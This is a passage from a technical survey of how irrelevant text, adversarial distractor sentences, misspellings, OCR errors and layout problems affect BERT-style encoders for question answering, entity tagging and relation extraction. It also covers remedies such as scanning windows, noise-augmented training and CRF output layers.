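In another test, adding text after the evidence did not reduce accuracy. The document grew from 400 to 2,000 tokens, always with 100 tokens of office text before the evidence. Accuracy rose from 29% to 38% for the released version and from 67% to 76% for the long-text version.

When the evidence came last, the same growth lowered the released version from 50% to 39% and the long-text version from 83% to 59%. Truncation caused part of the long-text version's drop, because some of the 2,000-token documents didn't fit in the window with the question. But that version had already fallen to 72% at 1,200 tokens, when everything fitted.

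Irrelevant text can lower the score even when it comes after the evidence. The released version scored 79% on the evidence alone and 62% when 800 tokens of office text followed it. It scored 42% with the evidence in the middle of the text and 51% with the evidence at the end.

ModernBERT's local layers might explain part of the advantage for evidence at the start. Evidence there comes straight after the answer options, so local attention can connect the two directly, which it can't do once 100 tokens separate them. Distance can't be the only cause, because evidence at the end scored higher than evidence in the middle. Laya also doesn't always favour early text. When Khan and T put two comments with different sentiments side by side, the released version followed the later one in 68% of cases.

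### Larger windows, longer training texts and scanning

Raising the window from 512 to 2,048 tokens improved accuracy in the main test by 6.2 points for the released version and 3.4 points for the short-text version. The long-text version gained 21.6 points because it could make much better use of the extra evidence the larger window included. Even so, this version had trained with a window of 1,024 tokens, and its accuracy fell from about 74% to 53% when the evidence started at token 1,000 or later, although no text was cut.

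Fine-tuning on long documents had the largest effect. When the evidence was fully visible, the long-text version was right 68.4% of the time, 27.6 points above the short-text version. When the evidence was outside the window, the two versions differed by 0.1 points. This resembles the gain that BERT taggers made on late positions after training on joined sentences.

The benefit depended on the type of distractor. In the test with different distractors, the long-text version beat the short-text version by 19.2 points with office notices, which resembled its training documents, and by 13.2 points with encyclopedic sentences, which were new to it. With texts from the other tasks, it did 2.0 points worse. It had apparently learned to ignore text that doesn't look like a customer's message, but not to pick the relevant message out of several. The long-text version also trained on more examples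 and with a larger window. Khan and T did not run a control with the same number of extra short copies, so the gain may not come entirely from the long documents.

The third remedy requires no training. The program scans the document in windows of 312 tokens, starting a new one every 156 tokens, and for most questions keeps the answer with the highest probability. On 1,120 documents of 1,000 or 1,800 tokens, this raised the released version's accuracy by 11.9 points, from 28% to 40%. A single window of 2,048 tokens reached 33%. Keeping the beginning and end of the document and dropping the middle gained 5.5 points, and choosing sentences that share words with the question and options gained 3.9.

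Choosing the most confident window works, surprisingly, even though confidence does not indicate whether the evidence was visible. Khan and T think the scan helps because each window contains fewer distractors, not because it finds the evidence. The scan needs 6 passes through the encoder for the shorter documents and 11 for the longer ones. In their timing test, scanning an 1,800-token document took 226 milliseconds, compared with 117 for one pass with the large window. They did not test the scan with the long-text version, which may need it less.

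These results come from artificial documents and a single encoder, with one training run for each fine-tuned version. Real documents have headings, quotations and changes of topic that could make the evidence easier or harder to find. Laya also outputs a single choice, so a wrong answer can't be traced to the sentence that caused it, as it could be if the model returned a span of the text.

### Sentences that imitate the answer

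Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one misleading sentence to the end of each SQuAD passage. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", their program changed key words, replacing "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign". It then picked a fake answer of the right type, "Central Park", and combined it with the altered question to produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and rejected any sentence that answered the original question.

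This gives up to five sentences per question. The AddOneSent test adds one of them at random. The harder test, AddSent, tries them all and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. The table gives F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer. The BERT scores come from *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2019).

| Who answers | Original passage | Random added sentence | Worst added sentence |
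|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen models from before BERT, mean | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| BERT-large | 91.4 | 71.1 | 61.0 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

Adding one random sentence lowered BERT-large's score by 20 points, a smaller drop than earlier models had but a far larger one than people had. The harder test counts only the worst of several attempts, so much of the human drop there comes from the occasional mistakes people make anyway. *QAInfomax* (2019) reports that the smaller BERT scored 63.4 with a random sentence and 51.0 with the worst one.

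One added sentence hardly changes the length of the input, so dilution can't explain these losses. Jia and Liang examined cases in which four of the older models were right before the sentence was added and wrong afterward. In 96.6% of them, the wrong answer came from the added sentence, which contained a false candidate and shared many words with the question. This fits the secret-code experiments described earlier, in which competing statements did far more harm than neutral filler. Such sentences also occur naturally, for example on a page of staff news.

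Training on misleading sentences can give a false impression of success. Jia and Liang retrained one of the older models this way, and its score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, the score fell to 39.2. The model had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, varied the training sentences more to prevent such shortcuts. Together with added information about word meanings, this raised the F1 of another older model by 36.5% across several kinds of misleading text.

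The same problem makes a recent result hard to interpret. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) found that ELECTRA-base gave exactly the right answer to 85.5% of ordinary questions and 68.9% of AddSent questions. After fine-tuning on a mixture with 20% AddSent examples, it scored 90.0% and 88.4%, but they did not test it with the added sentence in a new position. Their training mixture for one of the larger models also contained 10,570 ordinary SQuAD examples, exactly the size of the SQuAD development set they used for testing. If these are the same questions, the scores are too high.

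Another remedy changes the token vectors slightly during training, in the direction that increases the error most. Its best version raised BERT-large's AddSent score from 61.0 to 63.5, and Yang and colleagues attribute most of that gain to better answers in general. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) reports a gain of about 5% for RoBERTa-base. Small changes to vectors don't resemble a whole false statement, so their limited protection makes sense.

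### When a model can return no answer

Many extraction programs also need to recognise when a text contains no answer. Tran and Kretchmar (2024), in *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, trained BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions. When they added two kinds of misleading sentences to passages that did contain the answer, F1 fell by an average of 40.7 points.

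Models fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0 often returned no answer even when the passage contained one. The dataset's unanswerable questions closely resemble answerable ones but conflict with the passage, so the models learn to return nothing when they detect a conflict. A sentence that contradicts the question can therefore make them discard a correct answer elsewhere in the passage. If a program uses the model to fill in records, the entry will be missing rather than wrong.

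Tran and Kretchmar traced much of the problem to the assumption in the training data that each question has one answer or none. They gave about 20% of the answerable questions a second, artificial answer and changed the training loss so that "no answer" was no longer treated as a span. The drop shrank to 13.2 points, mostly because of the second answers. F1 fell from 83.3 to 78.4 on ordinary answerable questions and rose from 76.1 to 81.1 on unanswerable questions.

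### Do relation extractors use the evidence?

Document-level relation extractors label the relations between pairs of names across a whole document. DocRED, the usual test set, consists of Wikipedia passages labelled with 96 types of relation. More than 40% of its relations require information from several sentences.

Deleting an irrelevant sentence shouldn't change an extractor's decision if it uses the right evidence. *Document-Level Relation Extraction with Sentences Importance Estimation and Focusing* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of an extractor that correctly found that Brad Wilk is a member of Rage Against the Machine. Without a sentence about the band's record deal, the extractor no longer found the relation, although the sentence listing Wilk as the drummer was still there.

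Their remedy is to delete one random sentence at a time during training. If the predicted probability of a relation rises or barely falls, they treat the sentence as irrelevant to that relation and penalise any difference between the predictions with and without it. This raised the F1 of a plain BERT extractor from 56.3 to 58.9. However, they showed that predictions became more stable only for extractors that used older word vectors instead of BERT, and they did not report how often deleting a sentence reversed a decision.

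In *Did the Models Understand Documents?*, Chen, Chen and Zhou (2023) tested six relation extractors, one with BERT and five with RoBERTa. Annotators marked the words that a reader needs to identify each relation in 699 DocRED documents. The researchers then masked those words and left the rest of the text unchanged. The extractors still returned 79% to 89% of the relations they had found before.

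Reversing the evidence made even less difference. When a program replaced a word with its opposite or inserted "not", the extractors kept 90% to 95% of their predictions, almost as many as when it inserted synonyms (93% to 99%). Some of these automatic edits may not have cancelled the relation, so the masking result is stronger evidence. Such an extractor might well return Brightwell as Okafor's employer even when the text says she did not join the company.

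The extractors evidently used other cues, and names were the most important. Given only the two names, an extractor reached an F1 of 53%, about 85% of its normal score. A model may have learned a fact about a famous person in pretraining, so its prediction can be true even when the text no longer supports it. This knowledge is little help for a patient or a new company that never appeared in the training data.

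### Changing only the names

Chen and colleagues also replaced the names with ones not in the training data, and F1 fell from 61–67 to 6–8. But this test was too harsh. Meng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations*, point out that such replacements can change an entity's type, so the original labels may no longer be correct. A record label's name, for example, has to be replaced with the name of another record label.

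A fairer test replaces names in documents from DocRED and Re-DocRED, a version of DocRED with more complete labels. For each name, a program looked up the entity's exact type in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and chose another entity of that type. If a document used two names for the same company, the program replaced them with two names for the new company. It changed over 92% of the names and left the rest of the text unchanged.

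The best extractor, which used the larger RoBERTa, fell from an F1 of 79.3 to 57.0 on Re-DocRED. The same method with the smaller BERT gave these results:

| Measure | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| F1, all relations | 73.8 | 51.2 |
| Precision | 84.6 | 81.5 |
| Recall | 65.5 | 37.3 |
| F1, both names in one sentence | 76.4 | 59.9 |
| F1, names never in the same sentence | 71.6 | 42.5 |

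Precision barely changed, so the main effect was that the extractor missed relations. The loss was much greater when the two names never appeared in the same sentence. The extractor probably relied more on familiar names when the evidence was spread across the text.

The new names were also much less familiar. Only 7% of the replacements had occurred in the training data, compared with 27% of the mentions they replaced. The extractor therefore lost what it had learned about particular names in both fine-tuning and pretraining, and the test doesn't separate the two effects.

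Training on renamed documents recovered about half of the score lost to renaming. Meng and colleagues paired every training document with a renamed copy and penalised differences between the predictions for the two. The best extractor's score rose from 57.0 to 68.9 on documents with new names and fell from 79.3 to 77.5 on the originals. For the BERT extractor, simply adding the renamed copies as extra training examples gave almost all of the benefit (62.1, compared with 62.8 for the full method). The copies require more memory in training, but the trained extractor needs no extra memory or computation.

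### Choosing a test for an extractor

An extractor can pass one of these tests and fail another. If it decides from names alone, adding sentences about other people may not affect it, so it would look robust to irrelevant text while also ignoring the relevant text. Masking the evidence exposes this fault, but only if readers have marked the evidence and nothing else in the document implies the relation. Renaming doesn't require marked evidence, but rare names may cause errors for other reasons, such as being split into more tokens.

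The right test also depends on what the model could guess without the evidence. Laya fell to chance without it because little besides a customer's comment hints at the comment's label. The DocRED extractors kept most of their predictions because Wikipedia is full of well-known names. To test an extractor for hospital notes or internal reports, a programmer should therefore rename the entities first, then add sentences of the same form about other people. The extractor should still predict the correct relation after both changes, but not after the evidence is removed.

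None of these tests combines long documents with structured output. Laya's documents were long, but the task required only one choice, and few DocRED documents exceed 450 tokens. The renaming test suggests that F1 may be lower on longer documents, because they usually contain more entities. For the BERT extractor on Re-DocRED, each additional entity in a document lowered F1 by about 0.24 points with the original names and 0.69 points with new ones.

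## Misspellings, scanning errors and broken layout

Unlike irrelevant text, misspellings and errors in scanning or speech recognition can damage the name itself.

### What one wrong character changes

BERT's tokenizer splits a text into words at spaces and punctuation marks. It then divides each word into pieces from its vocabulary, each time taking the longest piece that matches the start of what remains. A common word matches as a whole, but a single wrong letter can break it into several pieces. The tokenizers of generative models have the same weakness. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is a single token, but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". An extra "s" turns "assembly" into "ass" and the rare piece "sembly", according to *LiteToken* (2026).

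Rare names are usually in pieces already, and an error changes the pieces. Suppose the vocabulary splits "Okafor" and two scanning errors as follows, where a hyphen marks a piece that continues a word:

| Text | Pieces |
|---|---|
| Okafor | Ok, -af, -or |
| 0kafor | 0, -ka, -for |
| 0kaf or | 0, -ka, -f, or |

Replacing the "O" with a zero changes all three pieces, and pieces with similar spellings do not necessarily have similar vectors. A tagger that uses the first piece of each word therefore starts from the vector for the digit 0, and the later layers have to recover the name from context.

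The stray space does more damage because it splits one word into two. The second word now has the vector of the conjunction "or" and needs its own tag. If the tagger labels it O, the name ends too early. Even if every tag is correct, the program returns "0kaf or", which won't match "Okafor" in a database.

Extra pieces also fill the window and move all later tokens to new positions. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) added simulated typing errors to film reviews and sentence pairs. At an error rate of 40%, BERT's inputs were about 30% longer, so a document that exactly filled the window when clean would lose almost a quarter of its text. Occasional errors add much less length. The misspelled prompts in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) had only 8% more tokens on average.

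*An Analysis of the Performance of Named Entity Recognition over OCRed Documents* (Hamdi, Jean-Caurant and colleagues, 2019) shows how scanning errors can change the spans a tagger finds. Its example is the sentence "Pierre Van Hoydonk scored for Glasgow Rangers", tagged by an older recurrent network. When the scanner read the name as "Dierre Van Hoyoonk", the tagger labelled only "Dierre Van" as a person. In a blurred scan, "Rangers" became "Rimfen", and the tagger labelled "Glasgow" as a location, although the scanner had read that word correctly.

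### How much entity taggers lose

For a controlled comparison, Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2020), in *NAT*, corrupted the CoNLL-2003 test set in three ways. They imitated the character errors of Tesseract, a widely used scanning program, and replaced words with misspellings from two published collections. The same recurrent tagger used vectors from four sources, which stayed fixed during training. The F1 scores were:

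| Source of the vectors | Clean | Scanning errors | Misspellings, first set | Misspellings, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.9 | 68.2 | 65.7 | 85.1 |
| ELMo | 92.2 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 88.6 |
| FLAIR and GloVe | 92.1 | 76.4 | 75.1 | 87.6 |
| GloVe and characters | 90.3 | 71.2 | 70.9 | 87.1 |

BERT lost the most in every test. The other three build at least part of their vectors from single characters, which probably helps, but they also differ from BERT in other ways. Fine-tuning BERT might have changed how much it lost.

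Losses on real scans can be just as large. *Named Entity Recognition and Classification on Historical Documents* (2021) describes a test of a recurrent tagger on scans of the same text at different qualities. The tagger's score fell by 30 points as the character error rate rose from 7 to 20 wrong, missing or extra characters per 100 characters of the correct text.

The overall OCR error rate can also understate the damage to names. *Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription* (2026) reports that the error rate in historical Uruguayan documents was consistently higher within entities than in the full text.

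### Speech transcripts and typing errors

Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Text*, compared encoders with generative models on Bangla news. The task was to find the word that names an event, called the trigger, and choose one of 40 event types. One test set contained automatic transcripts of television news. Another contained the clean test sentences with simulated typing errors in 10% to 40% of the words. The scores are F1 averaged over the event types:

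| Model | Training text | Clean news | Speech transcripts | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Large (encoder) | News | 70.6 | 56.9 | 61.4 |
| XLM-R Large (encoder) | News and transcripts | 71.2 | 69.3 | 62.3 |
| BanglaBERT Large (encoder) | News | 68.9 | 58.3 | 50.3 |
| BanglaBERT Large (encoder) | News and transcripts | 68.8 | 69.4 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (generative) | News | 57.6 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
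| Llama 3.1 8B (generative) | News and transcripts | 65.0 | 66.4 | 61.6 |

The encoders lost more than Llama under noise, but they started from higher scores. XLM-R still scored highest on text with typing errors, where it lost only half as much as BanglaBERT. The two models' vocabularies may explain this difference. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that tokenizers that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to typing errors than those that use smaller pieces. BanglaBERT's vocabulary was made for Bangla, so it probably keeps more Bangla words whole than XLM-R's does.

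The transcripts contain different sentences from the clean test, so the drop on transcripts reflects the change from written to spoken news as well as transcription errors. Training on transcripts may therefore have helped partly by teaching the encoders how broadcasts are worded. This training hardly helped with typing errors.

Sijan and colleagues also separated sentences with a damaged trigger, the word the model has to tag, from those where only the surrounding words were damaged. With 40% of words corrupted, the larger generative models beat the encoders on damaged triggers. When the trigger was intact, most of the differences were no longer significant, and XLM-R often beat the smaller generative models. The encoders' main weakness is therefore damage to the trigger itself.

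### Errors in the surrounding words

Grammatical errors are useful for testing the effect of damaged context because they can leave every name unchanged. In *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors*, Yin, Long and colleagues (2020) imitated errors from student essays, such as wrong prepositions, verb forms and word choices. They fine-tuned BERT to tag names and then altered only the other words.

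Random errors in about 14% of the words lowered BERT's F1 by 3.1 points. When a search program chose the errors that hurt BERT most, changing about 7.5% of the words lowered F1 by 17.1 points. RoBERTa lost 2.5 points with random errors and 15.8 with chosen ones. Most errors in the words around a name are therefore nearly harmless, but changing a few important words can make the tagger miss an undamaged name.

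An error affects nearby words most. Yin and colleagues changed "a" to "the" in "produced by a nuclear reactor" and masked the other words one at a time. The probability BERT gave the correct word fell by 0.31 for "nuclear" and 0.42 for "reactor", but hardly changed for the two words before the error.

Where a test places its errors strongly affects the score. *MultiCoNER v2* (2023), a multilingual test set for entity tagging, corrupts 30% of the test sentences in some languages. In all of those languages except Chinese, it corrupts words in entities with 80% probability, which makes it much harsher than a test that spreads errors evenly.

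### Does document classification tolerate more noise?

Hassan, Wong and Woh (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, found that automatically correcting mild PDF extraction errors made no clear difference to a topic classifier. They fine-tuned BioBERT, a BERT model for biomedical text, to sort abstracts into prevention, treatment and epidemiology, then tested it on 103 abstracts containing such errors, with and without correction.

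They credit BioBERT's robustness to its subword tokens and its pretraining on noisy text. But a much simpler classifier that only weighs words was also robust. On 10,000 examples, artificial errors lowered its F1 from 0.773 to 0.765, and correcting them raised it to 0.772. The task is probably easy to solve from damaged text because an abstract contains many words that indicate its topic. The BioBERT test was also small and had no error-free version of the abstracts for comparison.

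A name has no such backup within a single mention. If each letter has an independent probability c of being wrong, a string of n letters survives intact with probability (1 − c)ⁿ:

| Character error rate | Three-letter string | "Ada Okafor" (nine letters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 91% |
| 5% | 86% | 63% |
| 20% | 51% | 13% |

At an error rate of 20%, a classifier can still use half of the three-letter strings in a document, but seven out of eight mentions of the name Okafor contain an error. A tagger can often recognise a damaged name from its context, so its score may not fall as much as the share of intact names does.

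*Syllable- and Word-Level Evaluation of Tibetan OCR* (2026) compares tasks most directly. To reach a preservation score of 0.8, entity extraction needed a syllable error rate of at most 0.7%, while part-of-speech tagging needed at most 7.8%. An encoder might tolerate more errors for entities, because the study extracted them with a generative model that failed to return usable output more often as the text got worse.

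Classification withstands errors better than tagging mainly when the text is long and many words support the same answer. Short texts give the model fewer other words to rely on. In Tang and colleagues' tests on short film reviews and sentence pairs, BERT lost 20% and 24% of its clean accuracy, respectively, at a typing error rate of 40%. Tagging is not always more fragile, since the random grammatical errors that lowered BERT's tagging score by 3.1 points also reversed 2% to 7% of its correct classifications. Tagging degrades most when errors fall on the names.

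### Length and corruption together

Repushko and Chepel (2026), in *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?*, varied the length and error rate of texts from ancient Greek papyri. They trained classifiers on clean text and tested them on copies with exact character error rates from 1% to 50%. On average, the classifiers kept at least 90% of their performance up to an error rate of 20% when separating documents from literature, 7.5% when identifying the type of document, and 3% when estimating its date.

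Errors did less harm in longer texts. For document type, the best classifier kept 90% of its performance up to a 3% error rate on texts under 100 letters and up to 15% on longer ones. A 500-letter text with 20% errors still has about 250 intact three-letter strings, five times as many as an error-free text of 50 letters.

Real errors did less harm than artificial ones. Repushko and Chepel ran a handwriting recogniser on 373 papyri and compared its output with artificial copies that had the same number of errors. The best classifier of document type scored 0.86 on clean text, 0.82 on the recogniser's output and 0.50 on the artificial copies. Three quarters of the real errors were next to another error, so more of the surrounding text stayed intact. Tests with evenly scattered errors may therefore overestimate the damage to ordinary text. But scanners tend to make more errors within entities,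 so these tests may underestimate the damage to names.

No published study appears to vary length and corruption together for entity tagging, coreference or relation extraction. A longer document may repeat a name, though each mention is still just as likely to be corrupted. If each of five mentions has a 13% chance of surviving intact, there is about a 50% chance that at least one does. The repetition helps a program that needs one record per document, as long as it can link the damaged mentions to the intact one, but it doesn't improve a score that counts every mention. The errors also add tokens, so a long document is more likely to exceed the encoder's window.

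### Broken layout

A scanner can read every character correctly and still put the words in the wrong order. If it reads straight across two columns, it joins halves of unrelated sentences. BERT relies heavily on nearby words, so this can remove the context that identifies a name. Line breaks cause a smaller problem because BERT's tokenizer treats them as spaces, but it splits a name hyphenated at the end of a line, such as "Brightwell", into "Bright", "-" and "well". Newer taggers also have trouble with layout. Privacy Filter, for example, makes errors at line breaks and odd spacing.

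One remedy is to give the encoder each word's coordinates on the page. LayoutLM adds them to the token vectors. Pham, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Long Document with Different Position-Aware Attentions*, compared it with text-only encoders on scanned forms, which all fit in 512 tokens, and on confidentiality agreements averaging 2,540 words:

| Encoder | Window | F1 on forms | F1 on agreements |
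|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 512 | 60.3 | 47.1 |
| LayoutLM-base | 512 | 78.7 | 55.7 |
| Longformer-base | 4,096 | 71.4 | 61.8 |

Coordinates helped most on the forms, where the position of a word often shows whether it is a question or an answer. On the long agreements, a larger window helped more. The encoders differ in their pretraining, so the coordinates and the window may not explain all the gains. Using coordinates requires the original page or a scanner that records them, so this method can't help when only a plain text file is available.

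### Correcting the text first

Correcting misspellings with a separate program requires no change to the encoder, but it can destroy the names the encoder is supposed to find. In *FiRo*, Nguyen and Chen (2023) ran two correctors on a sentence about Alex Trebek, the host of *Jeopardy!*. One replaced "Alex", "Trebek" and "Jeopardy" with a symbol for unknown words. The other changed "Trebek" to "think" and "Los Angeles" to "less angeles".

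Their own corrector considers only words one edit away from the input word and chooses among them using the words on either side. Its vocabulary of 100,000 words is ten times the size of the first corrector's, so it keeps more rare names. On CoNLL-2003, BERT found more names with this corrector than with the others at every noise level. But on real typing errors from software projects, the corrector found only 46% of the errors, and only 51% of its changes were right. Without evidence from the context, no spelling check can detect an error that turns "Tom" into "Tim".

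Namysl and colleagues found that running a spell checker before their taggers did not help on noisy text and lowered scores on clean text. Hassan and colleagues' more conservative corrector changes a word only if the replacement scores clearly better, and it leaves short words and codes such as "IL-6" alone. It fixed 94.6% of the artificial errors in their test set and made no harmful changes to correct words, but they did not test it on entity tagging.

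Another way to limit harmful changes is to find the errors first. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes an encoder with 400 million parameters that marks likely scanning errors, so that a corrector can leave the rest of the text unchanged. But this adds a pass through a model about three times the size of RoBERTa-base.

### Training on corrupted text

The alternative is to make the tagger used to errors. For each training sentence x with correct tags y, Namysl and colleagues generated a corrupted copy x̃ by randomly inserting, deleting and replacing characters. The tags stay the same. Training then minimises

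L = L₀(x, y) + α · L₀(x̃, y)

where L₀ is the usual tagging error and α sets the weight of the corrupted copy. With α = 1 and a noise level of 10%, the BERT tagger's F1 rose from 68.2 to 79.3 on scanning errors and from 65.7 to 75.4 on the first set of misspellings. On clean text, it fell by less than 0.1. This recovered about half of the loss from scanning errors. A variant that penalises differences between the predictions for x and x̃ helped slightly less in both tests. Both methods roughly double the text to process in training, but add nothing when the tagger is in use.

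It is less clear whether the artificial errors must resemble real ones. In *NAT*, training on simple random errors worked almost as well as training on errors that imitated the scanner's. But the test errors were also generated one character at a time, so training and test noise had a similar structure. Repushko and Chepel found that training on artificial errors helped their classifiers handle artificial errors but not those from real handwriting recognition.

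Training on more realistic errors can help. In *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling*, Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2021) trained a network on scanner output to add realistic errors to clean text. Combining this method with word vectors learned from noisy text worked better than either simpler artificial noise or error correction. In *Data Centric Domain Adaptation for Historical Text with OCR Errors*, März, Schweter and colleagues (2021) also added imitation scanning errors to the training data, and improved on several strong taggers for historical Dutch and French.

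Real noisy text is the safest training data where labelled examples exist. *A Benchmark of Nested Named Entity Recognition Approaches in Historical Structured Documents* (2023) describes a French BERT model that was further pretrained on scanned text and then fine-tuned on noisy labelled examples. Both steps together made it more tolerant of errors in 19th-century directories. The main drawback is the labelling work, since annotators have to decide where a damaged name begins and ends.

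### Encoders that read characters, bytes or images

An encoder that reads characters or bytes avoids the sudden change in word pieces. Replacing the "O" of "Okafor" with a zero changes one character and leaves the other five intact. But the input is longer. If a token averages four characters, a character-level input is four times as long, and full attention needs 16 times as many comparisons. Some models reduce this computation by grouping characters or combining them with ordinary tokens.

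A study cited in *People and Places of Historical Europe* (2023) found that CharBERT, a BERT model that also takes characters as input, was more robust than BERT to scanning errors in early modern texts. But using smaller units doesn't make a model robust by itself. In Repushko and Chepel's comparison, artificial errors lowered the document-type score of ByT5-small, a byte-level model, from 0.77 to 0.38, while a small character-based network fell only from 0.74 to 0.58. Both had trained only on clean text.

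Tang and colleagues tested an alternative called PIXEL, which reads text as an image. A typing error changes only a small part of the image and barely affects its length. At a typing error rate of 40%, PIXEL lost 3.5% of its clean accuracy on film reviews and 7.2% on sentence pairs, far less than BERT did.

However, PIXEL is harder to train. In repeated runs on sentence pairs, its best version came after a median of 21 passes through the training data, compared with 3 for BERT. Raising the learning rate from 0.00004 to 0.00005 reduced the number of successful runs from nine out of ten to none, while BERT succeeded every time. PIXEL was also less accurate on clean English, scoring 65.7% against BERT's 76.8% on one set of sentence pairs. Tang and colleagues tested only classification, so it is unclear whether PIXEL would keep its advantage when marking the exact boundaries of a damaged name.

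## How the output layer repairs or multiplies errors

Distant, irrelevant and damaged text affects the token vectors first, and the output layer can then reduce or multiply the resulting errors. Comparing neighbouring tags can correct an isolated mistake, but if the layer tests every pair of names in a long document, it has thousands of chances to return a false relation.

### Choosing a whole tag sequence

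A tagger that decides each word separately can label "Ada" B-PER and "Okafor" I-ORG, which the B/I/O scheme forbids. A linear-chain conditional random field, or CRF, scores whole tag sequences instead. Souza, Nogueira and Lotufo (2019), in *Portuguese Named Entity Recognition using BERT-CRF*, put one on top of BERT. For a text X of n words and a tag sequence y, the score is

s(X, y) = Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ P(i, yᵢ) + Σᵢ₌₀ⁿ A(yᵢ, yᵢ₊₁)

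P(i, yᵢ) is the score for giving word i the tag yᵢ, computed from BERT's vector for that word. A(yᵢ, yᵢ₊₁) is a learned score for the transition from one tag to the next, and y₀ and yₙ₊₁ are artificial tags that mark the start and end. The probability of a tag sequence with total score s is exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all possible sequences. Training raises this probability for the correct sequence.

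Twelve words with five possible tags have about 244 million tag sequences. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. It goes through the text word by word and keeps only the best path to each tag. Suppose the word scores for a two-word name are:

| Word | O | B-PER | I-PER | B-ORG | I-ORG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Okafor | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3.5 |

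The highest scores in each row give B-PER and I-ORG, the illegal pair. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every legal transition score 0 and every illegal one −100, including a start with an I tag. The best scores for "Ada" are then 4 for B-PER, 2 for B-ORG, 1 for O and −100 for the two I tags. For each tag of "Okafor", the algorithm finds the best previous tag:

- I-PER after B-PER: 4 + 0 + 3 = 7
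- I-ORG after B-ORG: 2 + 0 + 3.5 = 5.5
- O after B-PER: 4 + 0 + 1 = 5
- B-PER or B-ORG after B-PER: 4 + 0 + 0 = 4

The highest total is 7, for B-PER, I-PER, so the model tags the name correctly. The same procedure can spread an error. If "Okafor" scored 5.5 for I-ORG instead of 3.5, the organisation path would have the highest total, 7.5, and "Ada" would lose its correct B-PER tag.

Viterbi can't help when the encoder gets the whole name wrong. Suppose the name appears in a list of companies, which misleads the encoder into scoring "Ada" 2 for B-PER and 4 for B-ORG, and "Okafor" 2 for I-PER and 4 for I-ORG. The organisation sequence totals 8 and the person sequence 4. Both are legal, so the program returns the higher-scoring one and labels Ada Okafor an organisation. Transition scores don't vary with the text, so they could only correct this name by favouring persons by more than 4 points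 in every text.

A CRF's transition scores also connect only the labels of neighbouring words, so the model can label "Okafor" a person in the first paragraph and an organisation in the tenth.

### What a CRF adds to BERT

CRFs were a clear improvement for older taggers. *Optimal Hyperparameters for Deep LSTM-Networks for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2017) reports that a recurrent tagger without one gave invalid tags to 1.5% to 2% of entities, and that adding one raised scores by 0.19 to 0.85 points on all but one task. With BERT-type encoders, the results are mixed. Souza and colleagues tested Portuguese documents with ten entity types. Ech-Chammakhy, Azrara and colleagues (2026), in *STINER*, tested posts on X about cyberattacks. The F1 scores were:

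| Text | Encoder | Separate tags | CRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese documents | Multilingual BERT | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| Portuguese documents | Portuguese BERT-base | 78.0 | 77.7 |
| Portuguese documents | Portuguese BERT-large | 77.9 | 78.7 |
| Security posts | BERT-base | 85.0 | 83.1 |
| Security posts | Twitter-RoBERTa | 89.2 | 83.8 |
| Security posts | SecBERT | 71.7 | 76.9 |
| Security posts | CySecBERT | 87.0 | 84.9 |
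| Security posts | DarkBERT | 89.3 | 84.1 |

On the Portuguese documents, models with a CRF mostly had higher precision and lower recall than models without one. The CRF may not be the cause, because when Souza and colleagues trained the models without one, they gave errors on words outside names a hundredth of their normal weight, which encourages a tagger to return more names.

Ech-Chammakhy and colleagues attribute their lower scores with a CRF to the irregular grammar of the posts, which they think breaks the rules for tag transitions. But those rules only restrict which tags can follow each other, and the correct tag sequence always obeys them, however irregular the grammar. A likelier cause is that the CRF was poorly trained, since there were only about 1,470 training posts. Souza and colleagues trained their output layer at 20 times BERT's learning rate, and settings like this may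 determine whether a CRF helps.

CRFs made little difference in other comparisons. In *Win-Win Cooperation* (2022), they raised F1 by an average of only 0.11 points on six entity datasets. *An Empirical Study of Causal Relation Extraction Transfer* (2025) found a significant gain from them on just one dataset with BERT and on none with BioBERT.

CRFs tend to help most when the encoder's vectors are weak. On the security posts, only SecBERT, the weakest encoder in the table, gained from a CRF. When Souza and colleagues froze BERT instead of fine-tuning it, the CRF added 1.4 to 2.6 points on the ten entity types. *BERT Meets Chinese Word Segmentation* (2019) describes the same pattern within one encoder. The tagger did better with a CRF when it used only BERT's first layer, but the gap closed by the time it used all twelve.

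*Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks* (2016) explains that, in theory, a model that makes one decision at a time can represent any distribution over outputs if each decision can use the whole input and all earlier decisions. BERT gives each decision access to the whole input. A tagger that labels each word separately still ignores the earlier tags, but this does little harm when the text alone makes each tag nearly certain.

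The CRF lowered the scores of the four best encoders on the security posts, even though these are full of hashtags and abbreviations. The earlier reasoning suggests that a CRF might be more useful on corrupted text, where the vectors are worse.

### Legal tags without a CRF

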